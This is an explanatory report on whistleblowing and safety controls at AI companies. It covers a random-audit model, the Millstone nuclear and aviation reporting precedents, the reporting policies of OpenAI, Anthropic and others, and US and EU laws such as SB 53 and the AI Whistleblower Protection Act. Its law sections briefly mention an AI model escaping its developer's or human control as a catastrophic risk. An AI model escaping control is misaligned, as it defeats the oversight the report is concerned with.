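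If the company investigates only after a report, the manager loses nothing by making this threat. The employee stays silent, so there is no investigation and the manager never has to carry out the threat. Suppose auditors also examine some projects at random. If they pick the manager's project, he loses 10 from the investigation and 40 from carrying out the threat against someone who kept quiet. With a 10% chance of an audit, his average loss is 0.1 × (10 + 40) = 5.

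| Chance of an audit without a report | Manager's average loss if he silences her | Manager's loss if he lets her report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 15 | 10 |

Once the chance of an audit is above 20%, the manager does better to let the employee report. If he also gains less than 10 from hiding the danger, his best choice is not to hide it. The audits protect the employee because most of them have nothing to do with her, so an investigation no longer shows that she talked.

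In the working-paper version, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that leaving some reports uninvestigated can even be best. In the example, if the company investigated only half of the reports, the manager would lose 5 on average by letting the employee speak, and an audit rate just above 10% would be enough to make silencing the employee a bad choice. This saves money, but a company working with a dangerous technology should pay for more audits instead, because ignoring half the warnings about it would be reckless.

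The model assumes that the manager will carry out his threat, even when it hurts him and he has no reason to think the employee spoke. If he could quietly back out, he would fear audits less, but the threat might also frighten employees less. The extra protection also helps people who make false accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel warn that when there are such people, complaints can fall even while wrongdoing rises.

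Random audits are an institutional control, so in this model employees speak up because a control is already operating. An AI company could go further and have an independent team retest every AI model before release, so that a retest would reveal nothing about who had complained. The evaluator could still help by telling the team where to look, but the retest would happen whether or not she reported.

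### Millstone and nuclear power

The Millstone nuclear plant in Waterford, Connecticut, had an internal reporting programme that failed for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, described the failure in its *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996). The operator had reviewed the programme repeatedly since 1991, and its reviewers kept finding that managers resolved problems inadequately and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them. In January 1996 another review found many of the same problems, because the operator hadn't carried out the earlier recommendations effectively.

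Employees went to the regulator instead. The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year about Millstone through its allegation programme, which lets anyone report a safety concern to it directly, and it took this as a sign that the operator's own programme wasn't working. A redacted NRC record describes one employee who complained to the company about the plant's spent fuel, warned in writing that he might go to the NRC, and did so after deciding that an internal task force wasn't dealing with his concerns. The NRC's conclusion is compatible with Stubben and Welch's findings, which are about internal reports. It can be healthy for employees to tell their managers about a lot of problems, but it is a bad sign if they often feel they have to tell the regulator.

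Reporting outside the company also had weaknesses. A State of Connecticut advisory council reported in 1996 that both the company and the NRC had failed to respond to employees' concerns in a timely and appropriate manner. NRC staff later acknowledged that some reforms already under way might have prevented the agency's problems with the Millstone allegations if it had made them earlier (NRC, 1997).

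Other controls kept the reactors shut. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reports that NRC investigators found possible violations in refuelling and spent-fuel cooling at Unit 1 in autumn 1995, around the time it closed for planned refuelling. In early 1996 the operator closed the other two reactors because of faults in an emergency cooling system and in valves that help seal the reactor containment. In June the NRC put all three in a category of plants that could not restart without a vote of its commissioners.

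That vote gave the NRC the authority to keep Millstone's reactors shut, which it used to change how the operator treated its employees. In October 1996 it ordered the operator to produce a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent organisation to oversee it, before restarting any reactor. Earlier reviewers could only recommend changes, but now the operator couldn't sell power from Millstone until it made them.

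The NRC required the overseer to be independent. It had to approve the organisation, and members must not have been directly involved in the activities they would oversee. They had free access to the site and reported to the NRC and the operator at the same time, at least every quarter, so the operator couldn't soften the findings first. The operator had to answer each recommendation. If an employee brought the overseer a safety concern, the overseer would encourage the employee to tell the operator or, failing that, the NRC. If the employee refused to do either, the overseer had to report the concern to the NRC.

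The operator chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose contract barred it from working at any of the parent company's plants for 12 months after the order ended. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, explains that the restriction was meant to stop the consultants from writing overly positive reports in the hope of future work. The operator later asked to drop it so that it could hire the consultants for periodic assessments, and NRC staff didn't object because the consultants had been suitably critical.

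Meanwhile the operator rebuilt its programme around intake, triage and investigation, and added staff to deal with the backlog. It ranked concerns by their importance to safety and set up a panel of employees to monitor the programme. The NRC let Unit 3 restart in June 1998. Over the next several months, NRC staff visited about every three weeks and did two evaluations that each lasted a week. By the end of the year, allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially, and surveys and interviews indicated that the overwhelming majority of employees were willing to raise concerns.

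This is encouraging, but all of it happened under intense supervision, so it doesn't show how the programme would have done alone. Travers recommended ending the order but admitted that there was still "some fragility". The NRC (1999) voting record shows that one commissioner who agreed relied partly on the operator's plans for later independent audits. The NRC also hadn't settled every old complaint. In the same month, its chairman asked a judge to review the 1996 dismissal of Millstone employees, according to NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999). The agency's inspector general had questioned how it handled concerns about why at least two of them had lost their jobs.

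The reporting programme depended on several controls that would have operated without it. Federal rules required a quality assurance programme, and the NRC sent its own inspectors. A separate order of August 1996 required the operator to hire independent engineers to verify that it had found and corrected the plant's design problems. These controls had also failed before, and the NRC called the operator's earlier quality assurance ineffective. But problems are more likely to be found when the NRC, the operator's quality staff, outside engineers and employees are all looking for them.

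The inspections also made it possible to check whether employees were speaking up. The NRC inferred from the large number of defects found at Millstone that some employees had been reluctant to report them. Suppose inspectors find 40 defects that employees already knew about, and employees had reported only 8 of them. The reporting rate for those defects is 20%, which nobody could calculate from the reports alone. A company without independent inspections cannot check its hotline this way.

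### Confidential reports in aviation

The US aviation system collects reports about a different kind of problem, mostly honest mistakes. *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the aircraft owners and pilots association AOPA, traces the system to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which found that people across aviation were not sharing information. Flying's *ASRS* identifies the crash as TWA Flight 514.

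The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces air safety rules, so a pilot who has broken one may hesitate to tell the agency. In 1976, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA agreed with NASA to set up the system of that name, which the FAA pays for and NASA runs. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and others can send in reports. A pilot's report to NASA goes outside the airline, so it is not strictly internal, but the system solves a problem that internal reporting also faces, which is finding a recipient who has no reason to punish the reporter.

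Suppose a pilot misreads a chart, flies at the wrong altitude, and reports it to NASA. According to AOPA, NASA removes everything that could identify her before it enters the information in a database, and the FAA sees only this version. NASA also publishes its findings. If twenty pilots report misreading the same chart, that suggests the chart should be redesigned, and nobody needs to know who the pilots were to see this.

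Pilots also get limited immunity. A federal regulation forbids the FAA from using the reports for enforcement, except in cases that involve accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns about the wrong altitude from another source, such as a controller, it can still bring a case, but it will waive the penalty if the pilot filed her report in time and meets the other conditions.

According to NASA, the waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and only if the FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents or crimes get neither confidentiality nor the waiver, and NASA forwards them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's identity attached. These limits are sensible. If deliberate violations qualified, a pilot could break a rule and then file a form to escape the penalty.

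The immunity gives pilots a reason to report, but it probably also affects what they report. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. A pilot who thinks the FAA has noticed her mistake has more to gain from filing than one whose mistake nobody else saw, so the database may underrepresent unobserved mistakes. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, puts the total at more than 1.5 million reports. That total shows that people use the system, but it doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented.

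Removing names also prevents the FAA from calling the pilot to ask what happened, and makes it harder to use her report to deal with one reckless airline. The system is therefore better at finding common mistakes than at stopping a particular unsafe flight.

Aviation supplements voluntary reporting with mandatory reporting of the most serious events. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that separate notification rules require accidents and certain other incidents to be reported to federal authorities. The FAA can also change safety rules and punish people who break them. NASA can point out a confusing procedure, but it depends on the FAA or the airlines to correct it.

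An AI company could use a similar system to learn about accidental errors, such as an evaluator running a test with the wrong settings. If several evaluators made the same error, the company could fix the test without blaming any of them. The cyberattack example is different because the executives know about the test results and choose to release the model anyway. The evaluator needs someone who can hold the release. She doesn't need immunity, because she has broken no rules, and the problem is already clear without a pattern across many anonymous reports.

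## What can an employee of an AI company report, and to whom?

In the cyberattack example, the evaluator's options for responding to the release would depend on which AI company employed her. OpenAI has published its internal reporting policy. Anthropic has published its procedure for reporting breaches of its main safety policy, but not its other reporting policies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published at most fragments of their policies, so outsiders know about their reporting channels mainly from the companies' own answers to a survey.

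### OpenAI

OpenAI first published a policy in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit contracts. In January 2026 it replaced that three-page document with a 13-page one that covers employees, contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. The new version separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns" (OpenAI, 2026).

Misconduct mostly means breaking a law or a company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process, and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities. The evaluator's report would easily qualify as a safety concern. She would only need to reasonably believe that the danger needed more attention, even if she couldn't show that the release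 was illegal.

OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. Employees can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the allegation is credible, an investigator collects documents and interviews people.

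OpenAI encourages employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, but they can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts and assesses whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can let the decision stand. It can also escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and sets no deadline for it.

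A review like this might have helped before the *Challenger* launch, because anyone who asked whether Aldrich knew about the O-rings would have found that he didn't. It would have done little about *Titan*, because Rush knew about Lochridge's concerns and had decided to carry on. The evaluator's case is more like *Titan*, so Compliance could close her report on the grounds that the right people had made a business decision. Even escalation to the Safety Advisory Group might not be enough, since OpenAI's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside assessment of nine AI companies, recommends taking that power away from them.

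She might do better to report the misleading public statement, which OpenAI would have to treat as possible misconduct if the statement broke a law or company policy. Intentional breaches of the company's AI safety policies also count as misconduct, but OpenAI lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. How OpenAI treats her report could therefore depend on whether somebody broke the rules on purpose, which she may not know. Vandekerckhove advises that reporters shouldn't have to classify the problem, which is especially relevant here because the classification affects whether anyone formally investigates.

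OpenAI's staff may also report to any government authority without telling the company first. Leaking confidential information to the media counts as misconduct, although according to an appendix for the European Union, the law there protects some public disclosures, such as warnings of an imminent danger to the public. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that confidentiality agreements still forbid employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

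### Anthropic

Anthropic's published procedure covers only its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under the July 2026 version, staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter. It also promises to tell the board promptly if it confirms a report that involves a material safety risk.

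The Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy and receives complaints that someone has broken it, a conflict of interest much like Mulloy's at NASA. Letting employees choose another recipient reduces this problem. If a report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, but that member need not be independent of management. In December 2025, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

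The bigger obstacle for the evaluator is that her concern may not be a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it assesses cyberattack capabilities under a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with regulations. The same page lists an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a forum for general safety concerns, and a channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The evaluator could use the forum, but the company describes only the channel for policy violations as anonymous.

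Anthropic's unpublished policies may fill this gap. In late 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, that its reporting policy covered misleading statements about AI capabilities and credible safety concerns, even where no one had broken a specific policy. If so, the evaluator could report both the weak safeguards and the public statement, but an employee who had read only the published documents wouldn't know that.

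A channel for reporting breaches of a company's commitments also covers less when the company commits to less. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated many of its safety plans as public goals rather than firm commitments. Missing one of these goals would probably not count as a breach, but hiding the failure might, because Anthropic has committed to discussing missed goals in its regular risk reports.

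Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise doesn't mention confidentiality agreements, so it protects general criticism better than the disclosure of documents.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. Its answers, the most favourable in several respects, included protection for former employees, contractors and suppliers, and a final outcome within 90 days. If the company missed a deadline, a whistleblower could escalate the matter internally or go to a regulator.

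These answers would cover most of what the evaluator needs, but companies gave them by choosing options on a form, and outsiders can't compare them with policies they haven't seen. One of OpenAI's answers shows why that comparison matters. It chose the option for a policy that fully protects disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, when internal channels fail, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

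xAI's answers were much weaker. The company said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, set no deadlines, and listed no specific forms of retaliation that it prohibited. An evaluator there could report a dangerous model under the policy only if she could connect the danger to a legal violation. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI explained that it kept the policy private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a poor reason, since people deciding whether to become employees would benefit from reading it. xAI did not submit answers for the 2026 index, so its 2025 answers may be out of date.

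According to Fortune (2025), Meta was the only one of five American companies that hadn't answered the survey by December 2025. It answered for the 2026 index. The Future of Life Institute then called Meta's scores for policy quality reasonable, but said the company undermined its policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta used an arbitration clause to bar Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company.

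The table compares the five companies. An asterisk marks an answer from the late-2025 survey, and "unclear" means that neither a published policy nor that survey settles the point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees, contractors and other service providers | Staff; also former employees, contractors and partners* | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers and partners* | Unclear | Employees; others unclear* |
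| Which concerns count | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; other safety concerns* | Legal and safety-policy breaches, other safety concerns, misleading statements* | Unclear | Legal violations* |
| Who receives reports | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, Security or hotline | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Several offices, a board member or an outside party* | Unclear | Manager, Legal or HR* |
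| Who investigates | An assigned team for misconduct; Compliance reviews safety concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, for breaches of the policy | Yes* | Unclear | Yes, but no specified technical protection* |
| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | "Promptly" | 7, 30 and 90 days* | Unclear | None* |
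| Access to the board | Compliance may escalate to a committee | Quarterly updates; direct if the report concerns the officer | Direct* | Unclear | Not a listed recipient* |
| Outside routes | Any government authority | Broad protection* | Broad protection* | Unclear | Regulators* |
| Regular outcome figures | None published | None published | None published | None published | None published |

### Should the company's lawyers receive concerns?

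Suppose the evaluator takes her report to a company lawyer. If the company later fires her and she sues, the lawyer's department will defend the company and will already have her account of what she knew. The company may also withhold internal discussions of her report by claiming attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep communications with its lawyers confidential.

In its first policy, OpenAI (2024) told employees that they could report misconduct to any member of the legal team. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) objects that a legal team's primary duty is to protect the company, not the person who reports. Transformer also saw a major conflict of interest.

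Company lawyers have some reason to take a warning seriously, because a disastrous release could lead to enormous lawsuits. They can also tell staff to preserve evidence. But once the company has released a model, admitting it is dangerous may increase the company's liability, and the evaluator can't be sure which risk the lawyers will care about more. It is safer for the lawyers to advise on an investigation that somebody else controls.

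OpenAI's 2026 policy partly addresses this by putting Compliance in charge of tracking concerns and by checking for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report. AIWI considers this a partial improvement, because OpenAI hasn't explained how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their reporting functions could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. If true in practice, that would answer much of the criticism. xAI's claim is harder to accept, because it also said that its compliance or legal department was responsible for the function. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond to Transformer's questions about their approach to whistleblowing.

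Moving reports away from Legal would not remove the risk of reporting internally. AIWI cites figures on whistleblowers who went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. About 75% of successful ones in 2021 had reported internally first, but such people accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the agency documented. If 75% of all its whistleblowers had reported internally first, their relative risk of appearing in a retaliation case would be

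(0.95 / 0.75) ÷ (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The two percentages describe different groups, so the comparison is rough. Still, the direction is unsurprising, since a company can't easily punish someone it doesn't know has reported. AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to consult their own lawyer before reporting internally.

### Outside assessments

AIWI rates companies on what they publish about their whistleblowing systems, not on how well those systems work. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, level 0 means a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. To reach level 1, it must publish the policy, including who can report, what they can report, how investigations work and how people who report are protected. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, so a company could reach it by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation.

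When AIWI launched its campaign for publication in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the six companies it rated that had published a policy. The other five included the French developer Mistral. One company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. In December 2025 AIWI counted Anthropic as the second company to publish, but in June 2026 its table still listed only OpenAI at level 1. AIWI may not have updated the table, or may have decided that a partial policy isn't enough.

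AIWI's January 2026 assessment of OpenAI did examine policy quality, comparing the company's 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Specialists including Vandekerckhove contributed to the analysis and reviewed it. AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI can't take credit for all of these changes, because OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations.

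AIWI found no procedure for appealing an outcome, no clear statement that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court, and no commitment to monitor the system's performance. It counted the new deadlines as a major improvement, but they are part of the misconduct procedure, so this is too generous for safety concerns. AIWI called its assessment preliminary and planned a fuller one.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers more companies. Three of its four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and record. Seven experts graded each company on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades also reflect company structure, the fourth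 indicator, and each expert decided how much weight to give the evidence, so they don't measure whistleblowing alone.

Individual criteria can be more informative. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) checked whether companies monitored for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation, and all eight companies scored zero. OpenAI has since said it may contact the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after closing certain misconduct cases. This follow-up could detect an immediate dismissal, but not a poor performance review or a missed promotion at the end of the year.

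The Future of Life Institute and AIWI can also judge the same company differently. According to Fortune, the institute's Max Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, while AIWI still rated Google DeepMind as not having published one. Both judgements are reasonable, because Google had disclosed more about its policies in the survey, but not the full documents AIWI wants.

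### Use, outcomes and trust

Even a complete policy doesn't show whether anyone uses the reporting channel or what happens when they do. AIWI says Anthropic has informally shared some information on use as part of a review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. None of the companies that AIWI rates publishes regular figures. Publishing outcome figures is feasible, though. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

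An AI company might worry that publishing the number of reports from a small team would identify the people who made them. Annual totals for the whole company would reduce this risk, and an outside auditor could examine individual cases in confidence. The most useful figures would include how often a report changed a safeguard or delayed a release, and how many of the people who reported still worked at the company a year later.

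Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could also check whether Anthropic investigated reports and updated the board. But the review doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could investigate every report promptly, wrongly dismiss them all, and still pass.

The evidence on trust comes mostly from AIWI's interviews and an anonymous survey. AIWI says a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed, across several companies, didn't know about or understand their internal reporting systems. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone took a training course on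 internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed, and people willing to talk to a whistleblower group may trust their employers less than their colleagues do.

A company could get better evidence by having an outside organisation survey its staff anonymously. Since people overestimate their willingness to speak, the organisation should ask staff whether they saw a safety problem in the past year, whom they told, and what happened next. The answers could reveal cases where someone saw a danger and told nobody, which a company's count of reports leaves out.

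## Can laws that protect whistleblowers stand in for laws that require controls?

A company can change its own reporting policy at any time, so employees need a law if they want protection that managers can't withdraw. Legislators who worry about dangerous AI can write a protection law, which forbids companies to retaliate against whistleblowers. They can also write a control law, which requires companies to address the danger itself, for example by publishing a safety plan, reporting incidents or admitting auditors. In 2025 protection laws looked much easier to pass, so it was tempting to start with them and leave control laws for later.

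### The case for protection

Bullock and Arnold argued for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act soon after Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. They think it is unrealistic to expect government agencies to keep up with AI development, so officials will need to hear from employees. They consider a ban on retaliation an efficient way to get more employees to talk.

The ban also requires very little of companies. Under Grassley's bill, a company could release whatever it liked without filling out a form or adopting any particular safety practice, as long as it didn't retaliate against employees who lawfully disclosed. Bullock and Arnold suggest that this may explain why even people who dislike regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, responded well to bills of this kind. One sponsor of the House version was Jay Obernolte,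 a California Republican who also led the push for a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.

Bullock and Arnold thought the United States was unlikely to make safety evaluations, audits or incident reports mandatory soon. If they were right, Congress was choosing between protecting whistleblowers and doing nothing, and protecting them is clearly better. That is a good reason to pass the bill, but it doesn't show that the bill would be enough. Bullock and Arnold don't claim that it would, since they see disclosure as a complement to regulation.

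Awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) average about $5 million per whistleblower. The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects if the information leads to an enforcement action with penalties of more than $1 million. Every award therefore requires a broken rule, an agency that can prove the breach, and a company that pays the penalty. This makes the awards at least as much evidence for securities regulation as for whistleblowing.

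An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful AI model cannot receive a share of a penalty, because there is none. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that Grassley's bill offers no direct reward. This could matter a good deal, since Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed a much larger share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards are most common. AI employees might qualify for money under existing laws in some cases, such as when their company defrauded the government or its investors, but they would receive it for reporting the deception rather than the danger.

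### Alexander's objection

Poppy Alexander is a whistleblower lawyer whose clients include former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. In *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (Bloomberg Tax, 2025), she objects to a system that protects whistleblowers but gives up on regulating the technology. Under such a system, individual employees would be the only obstacle to companies that had invested more than $100 billion in building AI products as fast as possible. She considers this at least unfair and potentially dangerous.

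Alexander traces the approach to the pandemic, when Colorado protected workers who raised health concerns because the law couldn't keep up with the emergency. In 2025 she testified for a Colorado bill that would have done the same for AI workers, but the bill failed. She says an effective system would have both whistleblower protection and clear regulation.

This leaves little for Alexander and Bullock and Arnold to disagree about. If only a protection law can pass this year, they would presumably all vote for it. Alexander's distinctive worry is that giving individuals the burden of speaking up might reduce the pressure to regulate the following year, since legislators can say that they have dealt with the problem.

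In mid-2025, there was some reason to worry that whistleblower protections would stand in for required controls. While Grassley was promoting his bill, other members of Congress wanted to ban state and local AI regulation for ten years. If both proposals had passed, a company would have had to tolerate its employees' warnings, but no state could have made it act on them. Obernolte supported both, which shows that a legislator could find the combination attractive.

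Congress passed neither. The Senate removed the ten-year ban in July 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require some controls. Grassley's bill, which was supposed to be easy to pass, still has not passed, and Obernolte himself now sponsors a federal bill with mandatory audits. Bullock and Arnold were therefore too pessimistic about controls, at least in the states, and perhaps too optimistic about whistleblower protection. Alexander's fear hasn't come true, but this is weak evidence against it because Congress never passed the law that was supposed to relieve the pressure.

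### The laws so far

The table shows the law as of December 2026. It leaves out the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September because the accord isn't a law.

| Law or bill | Status | Which disclosures it protects | Controls it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | In force | Reports of any breach of law | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Reports by risk staff of catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53 | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports |
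| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | None of its own; general labour law covers specific dangers | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | General state law covers specific dangers | Audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Article 87 applies since August 2026 | Reports of breaches of the act | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Reports of systemic risks to authorities | Detailed safety measures, outside evaluators in many cases |
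| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in the Senate | Reports of specific dangers, security weaknesses or breaches of federal law | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in the House; under revision | The June draft included some protection | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports |

#### California

SB 53 both protects employees and requires controls. It protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk.

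The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI criticised an earlier draft for not covering a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and the enacted list doesn't clearly cover that model either.

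SB 53 forbids developers to use a rule, policy or contract to prevent covered employees from making these reports. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to the harm she suffered, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This burden of proof is close to the presumption Vandekerckhove recommends.

California's SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. Some promises in company policies are therefore less generous than they look. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board, for example, match what the law already requires. The monthly updates could also help staff at OpenAI, whose policy sets no deadline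 for safety concerns, but only if SB 53 covers the concern.

The law's controls apply whether or not anybody reports. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A violation can lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

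SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give any official the power to hold back a release. In September 2026 California's governor signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that these set up state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The laws could make later audits more trustworthy, but certifying evaluators doesn't oblige a company to hire one.

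The evaluator in the cyberattack example would have trouble meeting SB 53's danger test. She expects tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that an infrastructure failure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The company could reply that a human attacker would be directing the model. She would have a better case if the company had not followed its published framework, or if its false statement was about a catastrophic risk, because SB 53 prohibits both and protects people who report them.

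#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for frameworks and gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't include its own whistleblower protections, so whistleblowers must rely on the state's general labour law. Sayidali and colleagues say that states mostly protect only reports of broken laws and that New York is the exception, but LawAI quotes an Illinois statute that covers every employee in the state who discloses a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

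Illinois SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. An evaluator in Illinois could then report a danger without proving that it was catastrophic or illegal, and an auditor might find it even if she said nothing. As written, this combination is better than California's. However, most employees who work on frontier models are in California, so relatively few can benefit from the Illinois whistleblower law. The audit requirement could have a wider effect if it applies to companies that merely offer their models in the state.

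#### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act, so it protects people who report an infringement, not a danger as such. The act's duties are broad, however, which makes this limit less restrictive. A company whose general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risk, and report serious incidents. Releasing a model with safeguards that the company's own staff can easily bypass may well break these rules, and an evaluator who reported it wouldn't have to estimate deaths or financial damage.

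The European Commission can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A report to the Commission can therefore reach someone with the authority to stop the model, but it's unclear whether a report to California's attorney general can. However, the directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it probably offers little protection to an evaluator in San Francisco whose employer fires her.

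Companies can voluntarily follow the general-purpose AI code of practice to show that they comply with the act. The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who give authorities information about systemic risks, which covers dangers as well as breaches. But this protection is much weaker than a right that an employee can enforce in court, and Meta refused to sign the code.

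### The bills in Congress

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley's bill would protect the evaluator more clearly than SB 53 does. It covers reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The evaluator has a test result for a particular model and evidence that the company ignored it, which is about as specific as evidence of a future danger can be. The bill also covers reports of breaches of federal law and of weaknesses that could let a foreign country or a criminal steal an AI company's technology.

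According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal law has protected reports of substantial and specific dangers for decades, and courts haven't required a catastrophe before someone may speak, though the main statute covers only government employees. Bullock and Arnold accept that the bill would probably not protect people who report highly speculative fears. An employee who thinks the model after next might escape human control would be in a weaker position than the evaluator, even if the possible harm were far greater. The bill also wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups.

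Another clause provides that employees' rights under the bill "may not be waived or altered by any contract". Courts sometimes refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees can't be sure in advance that a court will do so, and the threat of a lawsuit may keep them quiet. The clause would be especially useful where everyone has signed the same contract, because it would remove a pressure that can silence every witness.

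Lawyers disagree about whether the bill covers contractors. The Legal 500 says it covers past and present independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues treat contractor protection as an addition in a later version. Congress should settle this with a clearer definition, because companies increasingly hire outsiders to test their models.

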